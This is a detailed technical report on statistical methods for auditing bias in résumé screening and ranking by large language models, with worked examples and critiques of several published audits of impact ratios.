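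The method assumes that the disparity runs in roughly the same direction in every job. Suppose each group has 500 applicants for each of two jobs, and the employer selects 60 from A and 40 from B for the first, then 40 from A and 60 from B for the second. The ratio is 0.67 in each job, against B in the first and against A in the second, but the common ratio is 1.00. The pymetrics researchers worried about this warehouse-and-finance pattern, and the common ratio hides it as completely as merging the jobs does. The auditor therefore has to check each job's ratio before relying on the common ratio.

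### When race and sex are unknown

All of these calculations need each applicant's group, which employers often don't know. The federal questions and answers let an employer record the race and sex of people who apply in person by looking at them. For online applications, the practical choice is to ask on a form kept separate from the application, but many people don't answer. In the Barcelona data, 24% of records lacked the candidate's gender. In the pymetrics data, about 60% of applicants had no recorded race, partly because each employer decided whether pymetrics could ask.

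Bommasani and colleagues did not fill in the missing answers. They expect their results to understate the total, because the missing people include applicants to the affected positions and because some positions fell short of 30 only because answers were missing. That is reasonable for the count of people affected, but the ratio for any one position could be too high or too low.

When some applicants don't report their race, the measured ratio of selection rates depends on which applicants those are. Suppose a ranker selects 200 of 1,000 people from group A and 140 of 1,000 from group B, a ratio of 0.70. If 40% of everyone reports their race, the ratio among those who report is still 0.70 on average. Now suppose that applicants from B with weaker résumés are less willing to answer, so that only 25% of B's rejected applicants report their race, while the reporting rate for everyone else stays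 at 40%. The data then contain 80 selected out of 400 from A and 56 out of 271 from B, and B appears to have a slightly higher selection rate than A.

An auditor can check whether applicants with missing demographic data could change the result. In New York City's résumé-screener example, 250 applicants have an unknown sex or race. The ratio for women is 0.979, and no assumption about the 250 can bring it below 0.8. The ratio for Black applicants is 0.84, but it would fall below 0.8 if 22 of the 250 were Black applicants whom the tool rejected and the other groups' rates stayed the same. The city requires auditors to publish the number of unknowns, so anyone can do this calculation.

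The other option is to infer the group from names, sometimes together with addresses. This works acceptably for some groups and badly for others. Many Black and white Americans share surnames such as Williams and Johnson, and a first name doesn't show whether someone is non-binary. Random errors put some people in the wrong group, which moves the measured ratio toward 1. For example, if two groups of 500 people have selection rates of 12% and 8%, the true ratio is 0.67. The measured ratio is 0.72 if the inference is right for 90% of each group, but if it is right for only 75%, the ratio is 0.82 and the ranker passes the four-fifths test.

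Errors in inferring group membership distort the ratio most when a group is small. Suppose B has 100 of 1,000 applicants, and the inference is again right 90% of the time. It correctly labels 90 people from B but also labels 90 of the 900 people from A as B. Half of the people labeled B therefore belong to A, and the measured ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.84.

With an LLM ranker, the labeling errors may not be random, because the model's input usually includes the same names the auditor uses. Suppose 150 of the 500 people in B have distinctive names, and the LLM selects 6% of them and 12% of everyone else. B's true selection rate is 10.2%, and its ratio to A's 12% is 0.85. An auditor who relies on names will label only those 150 as B and report 0.50. That ratio is accurate for people with distinctive names, but not for B as a whole. To find out which way the labels are wrong, the auditor needs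 at least a sample of applicants who have stated their own race and sex.

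## Why language-model rankings break the tests' assumption of independence

The usual tests can give misleading results even when an auditor knows every applicant's group. The z-test and the confidence interval for the impact ratio assume that one applicant's result has no effect on another's and that everyone faces the same procedure. A written test with a pass mark comes close to meeting these assumptions, but an LLM that ranks résumés can violate them in several ways.

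Fisher's exact test assumes less, because it allows for the fixed number of places on a shortlist. It can still show whether group and rank are related in a single ranking of a real pool. It doesn't show how the same model would rank the next pool, and it isn't valid if the auditor runs the model fifty times and counts each run as a new set of applicants.

### The other résumés in the prompt

*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) has the model score each résumé in its own prompt and compares two candidates only afterwards, to keep other candidates from affecting a score. Pairwise and whole-list methods do not prevent this. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to choose paint for a child's room. The model preferred Pale Coral to Emerald Green in either order, but consistently chose Emerald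 Green when Beige was added as a third option. If the same effect occurs with résumés, which the study did not show, adding one applicant to a batch could reverse the order of two others.

Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models pairs of CVs for 700 job descriptions and had them pick the better candidate. The models picked the candidate listed first in the prompt 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 showed this preference.

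Other models favor résumés that come later. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, had four open-weight models compare stronger and weaker résumés for the same job. All four chose the stronger one more often when it came second, and two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chose it less than half the time when it came first. In lists of four, which the researchers tried in all 24 orders, the strongest résumé did best when it came last.

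In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on rankings of four applications. First-listed candidates gained an average of 0.11 of a rank, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect on the same rankings was 0.049 standard deviations, but the margin of error is too wide to say which effect is really larger.

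An auditor can't correct for position bias by subtracting a fixed bonus for the first position, because the bias varies with candidate strength and list length. In the résumé comparisons by Yin and colleagues, three older models tended to favor the first position among strong candidates and later positions among weak ones. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), which did not study hiring, models' choices moved toward the front as the number of options grew.

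If software feeds résumés to the model in random order, the position effect adds noise. If it feeds them in order of arrival, and outreach brought in most of group B's applicants late, the effect creates a gap between the groups. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) describes querying the model several times and shuffling the candidates each time. Yin and colleagues doubt that this reliably corrects the distortion, because a model that always picks the first option produces a tie after averaging, even if it has an underlying preference. Random order still breaks the link between position and group, which is what an auditor needs, but it may not reveal the better candidate.

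### Runs that differ

LLMs usually pick each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at a temperature of 0 the model should always pick the most probable word. But identical requests can produce different answers even at 0, as Yin et al. and Vohra and Ravikiran warn.

Similar totals can hide disagreement between runs. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) reports two runs of GPT-5.4, under nominally identical conditions, on 1,131 records for a literature review. The model kept 493 records (43.6%) in one run and 509 (45.0%) in the other, but the two runs disagreed on 94 records. If these had been job applicants, the selection rate would have barely changed, but 94 people would have received a different result.

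A change in scores affects a ranking only if it changes the candidates' order. If every score rises by five points, the top 20 stay the same, though more people may clear a fixed cutoff. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) describes an earlier audit by Rhea and colleagues that drew this distinction. They found substantial instability in Humantic AI and Crystal, two commercial tools that predict personality, when only irrelevant details changed, such as a résumé's file format.

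### New wording and new versions

A model update can change the ratio without changing how the model treats either group. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), GPT-5.1 gave the same résumés higher scores on average than GPT-5.2 did. An employer who switched from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 and kept the same cutoff would probably shortlist fewer people, which usually lowers the ratio. Roy and colleagues found that the score that best matched each model's own yes-or-no decisions varied from 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra to 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B.

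An update can also change how a model treats different groups. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) gave the same prompt to 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026, and Vohra and Ravikiran cite it as a case where the racial gap reversed direction between older and newer models. If an auditor pools decisions from before and after such an update, the opposite gaps could cancel out and lead the auditor to report no gap.

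The evidence that rewording a prompt matters is weaker. Gaebler and colleagues found similar patterns in GPT-3.5's ratings across several versions of their instructions. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications, one rewording lowered the ratings of Black candidates relative to white ones by 0.01 points on a five-point scale. Their initial estimate was 0.32 points because their schedule had paired Black names with weaker applications.

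Changing the type of answer makes more difference. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a résumé for a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but its yes-or-no answer remained yes every time. An audit based on yes-or-no answers would have missed a change that could move the applicant far down a ranking by score.

### One model, many employers

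When employers made their own decisions, a rejection by one did little to predict a rejection by another. Bommasani and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large firms, and found that assuming independent decisions predicted the pattern of repeated rejections very accurately. At pymetrics, by contrast, 42 models served more than one company, so an applicant rejected by one company was also rejected by any other that used the same model.

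Using different LLMs only partly restores independence. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten models choose between pairs of candidates in 76 occupations. They called a candidate systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that candidate less than half the time. If each model had independently turned down half the candidates, about 1.1% would have met that definition. The actual figure was 5.6% for base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 17.3% after the further training that turns them into assistants.

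Most of the added agreement appears to concern qualifications, so it isn't all error, but it still affects the statistics. When ten employers use the same LLM, their results show how it treats ten applicant pools, but they are not ten independent tests of the model. If the same person applied to all ten and was rejected each time, her ten rejections are close to a single observation.

### What 5,000 decisions are worth

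An auditor can generate as many decisions as the budget allows, and so can make almost any difference look significant. Suppose 50 résumés from each group produce selection rates of 50.5% and 49.5%. If the auditor runs each résumé 385 times and treats every run as a separate applicant, that one-point gap is significant under the z-test, even though there are only 100 résumés.

The standard correction comes from survey research, where interviewing ten people in one household yields less information than interviewing ten strangers. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in LLMs, credits the formula to the statistician Leslie Kish. Let *m* be the number of runs per résumé and ρ the correlation between runs on the same résumé, which is 1 if every run gives the same result and 0 if two runs on one résumé are no more alike than runs on different résumés. Then

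design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

effective sample size = total decisions / design effect

If a model ranks 100 résumés 50 times each, and decisions about the same résumé have a correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.8, or 40.2. The 5,000 decisions therefore provide only as much information as 5,000 / 40.2, or about 124, independent decisions.

| Runs per résumé | Total decisions | Worth, if ρ = 0.5 | Worth, if ρ = 0.8 |
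| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 133 | 111 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 182 | 122 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 196 | 124 |
| No limit | No limit | 200 | 125 |

Repeated runs can raise the effective sample size to at most the number of résumés divided by ρ, the correlation between runs of the same résumé. If ρ is 0.8, running 100 résumés no matter how many times gives an effective sample size of at most 125, which adding 25 new résumés and running all 125 once would also achieve.

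A correlation of 0.8 is realistic. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 judgments from seven open-weight models, with ten per item. The models checked answers against a reference rather than reading résumés. In the half of the data where correct and incorrect answers were equally common, correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

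The correction can make a statistically significant difference non-significant. Suppose 100 résumés are split equally between groups A and B, and the LLM evaluates each résumé in 50 runs. It selects A's résumés 30% of the time and B's 22%, so the ratio of selection rates is 0.73, below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. If all 2,500 decisions per group are treated as independent, *z* is 6.4. Dividing by the square root of the design effect, which is 6.3 here, reduces *z* to 1.0 and gives a p-value of about 0.31.

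Yin and colleagues treated repeated answers as independent samples. This is reasonable when the aim is to learn whether one model prefers one particular résumé to another, but it is a mistake to treat those answers as evidence about applicants in general.

### Tests that fit the data

The simplest solution is to average all the runs on each résumé and analyze those averages. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this approach for tests of LLMs in general. He also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because that can change the model's behavior, so an auditor should use the employer's setting.

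If the model compares résumés within a prompt, the résumés in a list affect one another, so the unit of analysis should be the whole list or the job. The same applies when an auditor writes several versions of one résumé. Roy and colleagues made 16,800 evaluations of 210 résumés, but those résumés were variants of only 14 originals, one for each job.

Clustered standard errors let an auditor analyze every decision while allowing for correlation within groups of related decisions, called clusters. In Miller's examples, the clustered errors were up to three times as large as the ordinary ones. Gaebler and colleagues clustered by the real application behind each set of altered copies, and Bone and colleagues by the underlying pair of candidates. Clustering can also narrow intervals. When Vohra and Ravikiran clustered their rankings by list, some intervals became 87% narrower and others 114%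 wider. The method needs enough clusters, and *GYROval* gives the usual minimum as about 50. With 11 to 20 clusters, a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time.

A bootstrap is often easier for the impact ratio. The auditor randomly draws as many jobs as the data contains, with replacement, and includes all the résumés and runs for each job drawn. The auditor then calculates the ratio, repeats the process several thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If the LLM scored each résumé separately for a single job, the auditor can draw applicants instead of jobs.

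Matched pairs call for another test. In a name-swap audit, the auditor gives the model two copies of each résumé that differ only in a demographic signal, usually the name. McNemar's test ignores the résumés where both copies got the same result, and compares the number *b* where only A's copy was selected with the number *c* where only B's was:

*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

Suppose an LLM screens 200 résumés, each in two copies, one for A and one for B. It selects both copies of 60, neither copy of 110, only A's copy of 22 and only B's copy of 8. The selection rates are 41% for A and 34% for B, a ratio of 0.83. McNemar's *z* is 14 / √30, or 2.56, with a p-value of about 0.01. An ordinary z-test, which treats the copies as 400 unrelated applicants, gives 1.45, which is not significant at the 5% level. Ignoring dependence in the data can therefore hide an effect as well as exaggerate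 one.

Repeated runs are also more useful in this design, because résumé quality cancels out and much of the remaining variation may be noise. In simulations in *AgentFairBench*, an auditor would detect an effect of half a standard deviation 97% of the time with either 50 matched sets run twice or 36 run three times, and 33% of the time with 12 sets run twice.

For ranked lists, the auditor can permute the names. Suppose there are 50 lists of 20 résumés, and the auditor randomly assigns ten names from A and ten from B within each list. The top five in each list go forward, and A gets 140 of the 250 places while B gets 110, a ratio of 0.79. If names made no difference, the model would have produced the same rankings under any other assignment. The auditor can therefore keep the rankings fixed, shuffle the names within each list thousands of times, and count how often the split is at least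 as uneven as 140 to 110, which here is about 4% of the time.

This test allows for any influence that résumés in a list have on one another, because it shuffles the names and leaves the rankings unchanged. If the auditor runs each list 50 times, each shuffle must give a list the same names in all 50 runs, so that the test doesn't count the repeats as new lists.

A small p-value shows that the names affected the rankings, but not necessarily because they suggested race or sex. Yin and colleagues found that Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 comparisons, although both names came from a set meant to suggest white Americans. An auditor therefore needs many names for each group. Swapping names within a group and making edits unrelated to demographics both provide baselines. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) found that the models that retrieve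 résumés can be as sensitive to non-demographic edits as to demographic ones.

### Forced choice between two candidates

Many audits show the model one candidate from each group and make it choose. Let *p* be the share of these contests that the more successful group wins. Both groups appear once in every contest, so their "selection rates" are *p* and 1 − *p*, and

impact ratio = (1 − *p*) / *p*

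When a model picks one candidate from each pair and the favored group gets a share *p* of the picks, the other group gets 1 − *p*. The ratio of the smaller share to the larger is below 0.8 when 1 − *p* < 0.8*p*, or *p* > 1 / 1.8 (55.6%). In Rozado's study, the models picked women 56.9% of the time, so the ratio of men's rate to women's was 0.76. They picked the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time and the second-listed 36.5%, a ratio of 0.57.

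Women won 56.9% of the 30,690 choices, and Rozado reports a *z* of 34. That calculation treats women's and men's wins as separate samples, although every win for one is a loss for the other. Testing the women's share against 50% gives a *z* of 24. The choices also share 700 job descriptions, but even if they counted as only 700 independent choices, *z* would be 3.7. The preference for women is probably real, but the ratio of men's wins to women's, 0.76, is not comparable with a ratio from a shortlist.

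A forced choice always selects half of the candidates, while a recruiter may select 1%. If scores follow a bell curve and the model compares random applicants from each group, a win rate of 55.6% corresponds to a score gap of about 0.2 standard deviations. As the earlier table showed, with that gap the ratio on a real shortlist falls from 0.84 to 0.58 as the employer becomes more selective, while the forced-choice ratio would stay at 0.80.

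Audits also tend to use closely matched candidates, which magnifies small preferences. If a model scored A's copy of every résumé at 85.01 and B's at 85.00, A would win every contest and the ratio would be zero. In a real pool, where applicants differ in experience and skill, a hundredth of a point would rarely change who was shortlisted. When the models Rozado tested rated the same CVs one at a time, women's average advantage was only 0.09 standard deviations. In the bell-curve model, that gap gives a ratio of 0.93 when half of applicants are selected and 0.85 when 10% are.

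Chen and Xiao (2026) show in *Beyond the Name* how much banning ties can affect the measured disparity. They tested nine open-weight models on résumés that differed only in an activities and interests section, which hinted at the candidate's ethnic background. When the prompt forbade ties, a comparison with the Anglo versions gave a ratio of 0.39. The models mostly chose whichever résumé came first, and they also favored résumés with the extra section, even when its content was neutral. When the prompt allowed ties, seven of the nine models tied at least 94% of the pairs and the disparity disappeared.

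Ties don't prove that a model is neutral, though. The models in Vohra and Ravikiran's study tied the candidates in every list where the applications were otherwise identical, whether the candidates differed in race or only in a hobby or neighborhood. Such lists can't show how a model would use race to rank candidates who differ in other ways. The ties disappeared when the researchers varied the quality of the applications and balanced it across groups, which let them measure the effect of race on rank.

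## What audits of language models found with the ratio

Bloomberg's reporters published an early test of résumé ranking by LLMs in 2024. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rank eight nearly identical résumés for each of four jobs: HR specialist, software engineer, retail manager and financial analyst. Each résumé carried a name typical of Black, white, Hispanic or Asian men or women, and the reporters shuffled the order. They counted a first-place ranking as selection. They reported that GPT put Black women first for the software job 11% of the time, 36% less often than the most successful group, which is an impact ratio of 0.64.

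Bloomberg's reporters published their counts but no significance test. Lerner ran one in *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis*, a post on the blog of a company that runs mock job interviews. If names had no effect, each of the eight groups would come first in about 125 of the 1,000 rankings for each job. GPT-3.5's choices differed clearly from that for financial analysts and HR specialists, but not for software engineers (p = 0.47) or retail managers (p = 0.22). GPT-4's choices did not differ significantly for any job, though the result for HR specialists was close (p = 0.06).

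The 0.64 and the p-value of 0.47 can't both come from the same 1,000 rankings. If Black women came first 110 times and another group 172 times, the p-value would be 0.004 at most, and Lerner doesn't explain the mismatch. The 11% on its own is unremarkable, however. With eight groups and no name effect, the lowest number of first places for any group would typically be about 109 and the highest about 141, a ratio of 0.77. A model unaffected by names would therefore fail the four-fifths rule in this test more than half the time.

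Bloomberg's result for HR specialists is stronger. GPT ranked Hispanic women first nearly twice as often as each group of men, so each male group's ratio to Hispanic women was just over 0.5. Lerner's p-value for GPT-3.5 on that job is below 0.0001, but Bloomberg's result comes from one job description and eight résumés.

### Names and embeddings

The second early audit tested the retrieval step, where software ranks résumés by how close their embeddings are to the job description's. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) used three embedding models, 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, from chief executives to schoolteachers. They gave each résumé first names typical of Black or white men or women. The last name was always Williams, which is about equally likely to belong to a Black or a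 white American.

One audit selected the top 10% of résumés and tested whether racial and gender groups were equally represented among them. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. Women's names had a significant advantage in only 11.1%. Black men's names fared worst and were disadvantaged relative to other groups in up to 100% of comparisons.

These percentages show how many tests were significant, not how large the disparities were. The direction of the disparities also depends on how the researchers chose the names. For one set, they chose white names that appeared about 5.5 times as often in a large body of text as the Black men's names, to mirror the US population. Wilson and Caliskan found that matching the names' frequencies differently could change which race the models favored in most cases. The models may therefore respond partly to how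 familiar a name is. That could still hurt Black applicants, whose names are rarer on average, but it would also hurt white applicants with unusual names.

Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, later calculated impact ratios from the same data. For one of the models, GritLM, they compared white men's names with Black men's and counted the top 50 résumés as selected. The ratio averaged 0.763 and fell below 0.8 in 55% of the rankings. They concluded that discriminatory outcomes were more likely than not.

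That conclusion needs a comparison with chance, which they don't give. They always divided the lower rate by the higher one, so a list that favored Black men also counted as a failure. If 50 places go at random to a large pool split evenly between two groups, the ratio calculated this way averages 0.81 and falls below 0.8 about 48% of the time. This benchmark is rough because the pools contained many copies of each résumé under different names, but most of the 55% could be due to chance.

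Names affected at least some of GritLM's rankings. The lowest ratio was 0.042, a split of 48 to 2, which chance almost never produces.

Wilson and colleagues also tried a lower threshold of 0.666, which they describe as the point where a split of 50 places becomes statistically significant. 21% of rankings fell below it. But that threshold corresponds to a 30–20 split, which has a p-value of 0.16. Significance at the 5% level requires a 32–18 split, a ratio of 0.56.

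### Real applicants and swapped names

Both of these audits gave every group the same résumés, but Gaebler and colleagues studied 801 people who had applied for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. Of these applicants, 67% were women, and 45% were Black, 39% white and 10% Hispanic. GPT-3.5 read each person's résumé and a transcript of recorded interview answers, and gave a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. The researchers used three cutoffs, counting applicants as selected if they scored at least 3, at least 4, or 5.

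When only a score of 5 counted as selection, Black and Hispanic applicants had higher selection rates than white applicants, and women had a higher rate than men. About a quarter of applicants received a 5, and the estimates at this cutoff were imprecise. With a cutoff of 4, white applicants had the higher rate, and men and women had similar rates. With a cutoff of 3, all groups had similar rates, but so few applicants scored lower that the ratio could hardly have been far from 1. Depending on the cutoff, the same ratings could therefore support a report of a gap favoring Black and Hispanic applicants, a gap favoring white applicants, or no gap.

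Even a clear gap in a real applicant pool may arise either because the model treats the groups differently or because their résumés differ in ways that the model would reward or penalize in anyone. A name-swap audit rules out the second explanation by giving both groups the same résumé. But it tests only whether changing the name changes the result, and a model can pass this audit while failing a test on a real pool, or the reverse.

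Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for a job. Model 1 does not use names, but it selects 30% of applicants with an unbroken work history and 10% of those with a gap in employment. Only 200 people in A have a gap, compared with 600 in B, perhaps because more people in B have cared for children. The model selects 260 people from A and 180 from B.

Model 2 ignores gaps but marks down B's names. It selects 40% of well-qualified applicants with A's names and 28% of those with B's names. For weaker applicants, the rates are 10% and 7%. In this pool, 300 people from A and 600 from B are well qualified, so the model selects 190 people from A and 196 from B.

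| | Selected from A | Selected from B | Ratio on the real pool | Ratio when every résumé gets both names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 (penalizes gaps) | 260 | 180 | 0.69 for B | 1.00 |
| Model 2 (penalizes B's names) | 190 | 196 | 0.97 for A | 0.70 for B |

An employer who ran only the name-swap audit would approve Model 1, which selects B's applicants at about two-thirds the rate of A's. Model 2 rejects people from B whom it would have selected under another name, but an employer who calculated only the ratio on its applicants would approve it. The ratio would reveal Model 2's bias only in a pool where B's applicants no longer had better qualifications.

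Gaebler and colleagues dealt with this by running both tests. They made eight versions of each real application, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. They changed the name, pronouns and college, and removed other clues such as a mention of a husband or wife. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral then rated the versions. On average, the models rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white ones. The racial differences were smaller for Mistral's models.

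The researchers then removed the names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and sex from the 801 real applications and had GPT-3.5 rate them again. The impact ratios barely changed. Most of the gaps in the real pool therefore came from either actual differences in qualifications or other details in the applications that correlate with race or sex.

### Proxies that a name swap misses

A women's college, a year out of work or a turn of phrase can indirectly indicate an applicant's group. Such details are called proxies. Gaebler and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on the redacted applications and found that it could still predict race and gender quite accurately. They pointed out that an LLM system that deleted names before scoring would pass any name-swap audit but could still penalize a group through proxies.

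Chen and Xiao tested whether LLMs can infer a candidate's cultural background from ordinary prose. In their 620 nameless résumés, with the listed languages kept identical, the models identified the background at a rate of 0.757. Removing names therefore doesn't prevent a model from recognizing a candidate's background, though recognizing it is different from penalizing it.

An audit's result can also depend on which cue it uses to signal a group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group changed models' answers in only partly overlapping ways, and both the size and direction of the measured bias depended on the cue. The paper also cites evidence that models make racist decisions based on dialect alone. A ratio of 1.00 from an audit that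 changed only names is therefore weak evidence of how a model treats applicants whose race shows in their schools or their writing.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes a method that tries to trace the effect of proxies on each decision. It resets a person's protected traits and the proxies for them to the values of the favored group, scores the person again, and flags the decision if the outcome changes. Ranking flagged decisions by the size of the change would direct human reviewers to the people most affected. In one test, reviewing 5% of decisions found 55% of the people harmed.

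However, the tests used US census records, with an income above $50,000 standing in for a successful application, and risk scores for criminal defendants. They involved no résumés or LLMs. Each proxy in those data is a separate column that an auditor can reset, but in a résumé it may be spread over several paragraphs. The method's reported accuracy is also high partly because Barach defines a biased decision as one that the same reset would reverse. The study therefore provides no evidence about how LLMs rank applicants, though the idea may be worth testing on them.

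### Name-swap audits of newer models

The largest recent comparison is *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, which gave 14 models pairs of candidate profiles for about 6,000 entry-level job postings. The profiles in each pair differed only in name, and the model answered yes or no to a phone screen. Each model judged 24,024 pairs for race, and 13 of the models also each judged 48,048 pairs for sex. The table gives the ratio for the group with the lower callback rate, calculated from the study's overall callback rates because the study reports gaps in percentage points.

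| Model | Released | Callback rate (race test) | Ratio by race | Ratio by sex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 0.98 (Black names) | 0.98 (women) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | 0.99 (white names) | 0.79 (men) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | 0.93 (white names) | 0.98 (men) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | 0.98 (white names) | 0.95 (men) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
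| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | 0.98 (white names) | 0.99 (men) |

Only one result, Claude 3 Haiku's preference for women, falls below four-fifths. All the racial ratios, including those of the eight models left out of the table, are 0.93 or higher. Of the 13 models released after 2023, none significantly favored white names and nine significantly favored Black names, though two of those nine results are no longer significant after correction for the number of models.

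The study describes this as a reversal between generations, since GPT-3.5 favored white names by 2.1 percentage points. But GPT-3.5 is the only model from 2023 in the test, and Gaebler and colleagues found that it rated Black candidates higher than white ones. They may have used a different version of the model, and their résumés, jobs and question were different. There is fairly good evidence that newer models rarely favor white names, but little evidence that older models consistently did.

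The study also notes that GPT-3.5's gap exceeds the 1.6 points that a large field experiment found among human recruiters. Comparing gaps in percentage points is misleading here because GPT-3.5 accepted 91% of candidates. In an older field experiment that the study cites, employers called back applicants with white-sounding names 50% more often than those with Black-sounding names, a ratio of 0.67, but the gap was only about 3.2 points because callbacks were rare. GPT-3.5 looks worse when rejections are compared. It rejected about 7.9% of candidates with white names and 10.1% of those with Black names, a ratio of 0.79, compared with 0.98 for acceptances.

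Vohra and Ravikiran found almost no effect of race in five models that were current in mid-2026. They put 40 pairs of first and last names on each of 12 invented résumés. The models shortlisted 56% of candidates overall, and the rates for Black and white candidates differed by 0.2 percentage points, which gives a ratio above 0.99. On a five-point rating scale, Black names scored 0.04 standard deviations higher, a difference that was not significant after correction. In further tests of ranking, any penalty against Black candidates was at most about a twentieth of a place in a list of four.

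The analysis might have found no effect because it could not detect one, so the researchers tested it by planting artificial disparities in another set of rankings, for medical triage. It detected the larger disparities, of a quarter and half a standard deviation, but could not distinguish the smallest ones from zero. A more serious limit is that the study used only 12 résumés, and the models might respond to names differently on others. The researchers also ran two models with step-by-step reasoning switched on, as many employers would, and the rating advantage for Black names almost disappeared.

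Preferences for women appear more often, as in Rozado's study of forced choices. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that seven of ten models had a significant bias against men in at least one of the three industries tested (healthcare, finance and construction). In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models given identical résumés under men's and women's names rated the women as more qualified and were up to three times as likely to hire them, which would put men's impact ratio at about 0.33 in the most extreme case. But the models also recommended lower pay for women, in some cases around 89 cents for each dollar offered to men, and an impact ratio for hiring does not measure that disparity.

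The preference can also depend on the job. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) built pairs of résumés from 186 job descriptions and had nine models choose one candidate or abstain. When both candidates had the same qualifications, the models often chose one anyway, and some favored Black candidates and women, for instance for software engineering jobs. When one candidate was better qualified, Claude Sonnet 4 chose that person 96% of the time. A model can therefore be good at recognizing qualifications and still favor a demographic group when candidates are equally qualified.

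The ratio may also miss an effect that has no consistent direction. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million summaries of résumés under different names. The facts stayed largely the same, but the evaluative language varied slightly with the name, mostly in the extreme cases. When an LLM made simulated hiring decisions from the summaries, the decisions were unstable in both directions. If a name gets some candidates in a group selected and as many others rejected, the group's selection rate stays the same and the impact ratio is 1.00.

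### A vendor's audit of real applicants

Ratios from real applicants look much worse. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) tested nine LLMs on about 10,000 pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024. All four researchers worked for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, and compared the LLMs with the company's own model. They removed names and contact details from the résumés, had each model score the candidate's fit, and used the median score as the cutoff. Candidates had reported their own race and sex.

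The lowest ratio for any racial group ranged from 0.64 for OpenAI's o3-mini to 0.81 for DeepSeek R1. For sex, all nine models had ratios above 0.8. Eightfold's own model had a lowest racial ratio of 0.96. The researchers concluded that LLMs are inherently biased and that employers should not rely on them alone.

GPT-4o's lowest ratio was 0.774, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.70 to 0.85, so the true ratio could be above 0.8. This ratio compares Native American applicants, whom the model selected 59.3% of the time, with Asian applicants, whom it selected 76.6% of the time. It selected 65.9% of Black applicants and 68.5% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.96. Llama 3.1-405B had a ratio of 0.667, with an interval entirely below 0.8. Both intervals understate the uncertainty because the researchers picked the lowest and highest of seven groups after seeing the results.

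More seriously, the audit merged applicants for many different jobs. If Asian applicants more often applied for jobs that matched their experience, even an unbiased model would score them higher. Since the models never saw names, any unfair treatment must have come through proxies, and the audit cannot separate proxies from qualifications. The comparison with Eightfold's model does show that a scoring system can produce much smaller gaps on the same applicants and predict more accurately who advanced, though that model had learned from hiring data and the LLMs were given only a prompt.

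Many candidates had the same score, so the median rule also selected different shares of applicants for each model, about 68% under GPT-4o and 54% under Llama 4 Maverick. The more lenient cutoff gives GPT-4o an advantage on the ratio that is unrelated to how it treats groups.

### Which results would survive another cutoff

With the bell-curve model, an auditor can convert two groups' selection rates into a score gap and use it to estimate the ratio at other cutoffs. For example, GPT-3.5 called back about 92.1% of candidates with white names and 89.9% of those with Black names. Those rates correspond to cutoffs 1.41 and 1.28 standard deviations below the groups' averages, so the score gap is 0.13 standard deviations. The percentages heading the last three columns are the share of the favored group that the employer selects.

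| Result | Ratio in the audit | Score gap | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, Black and white names | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, white and Black names | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
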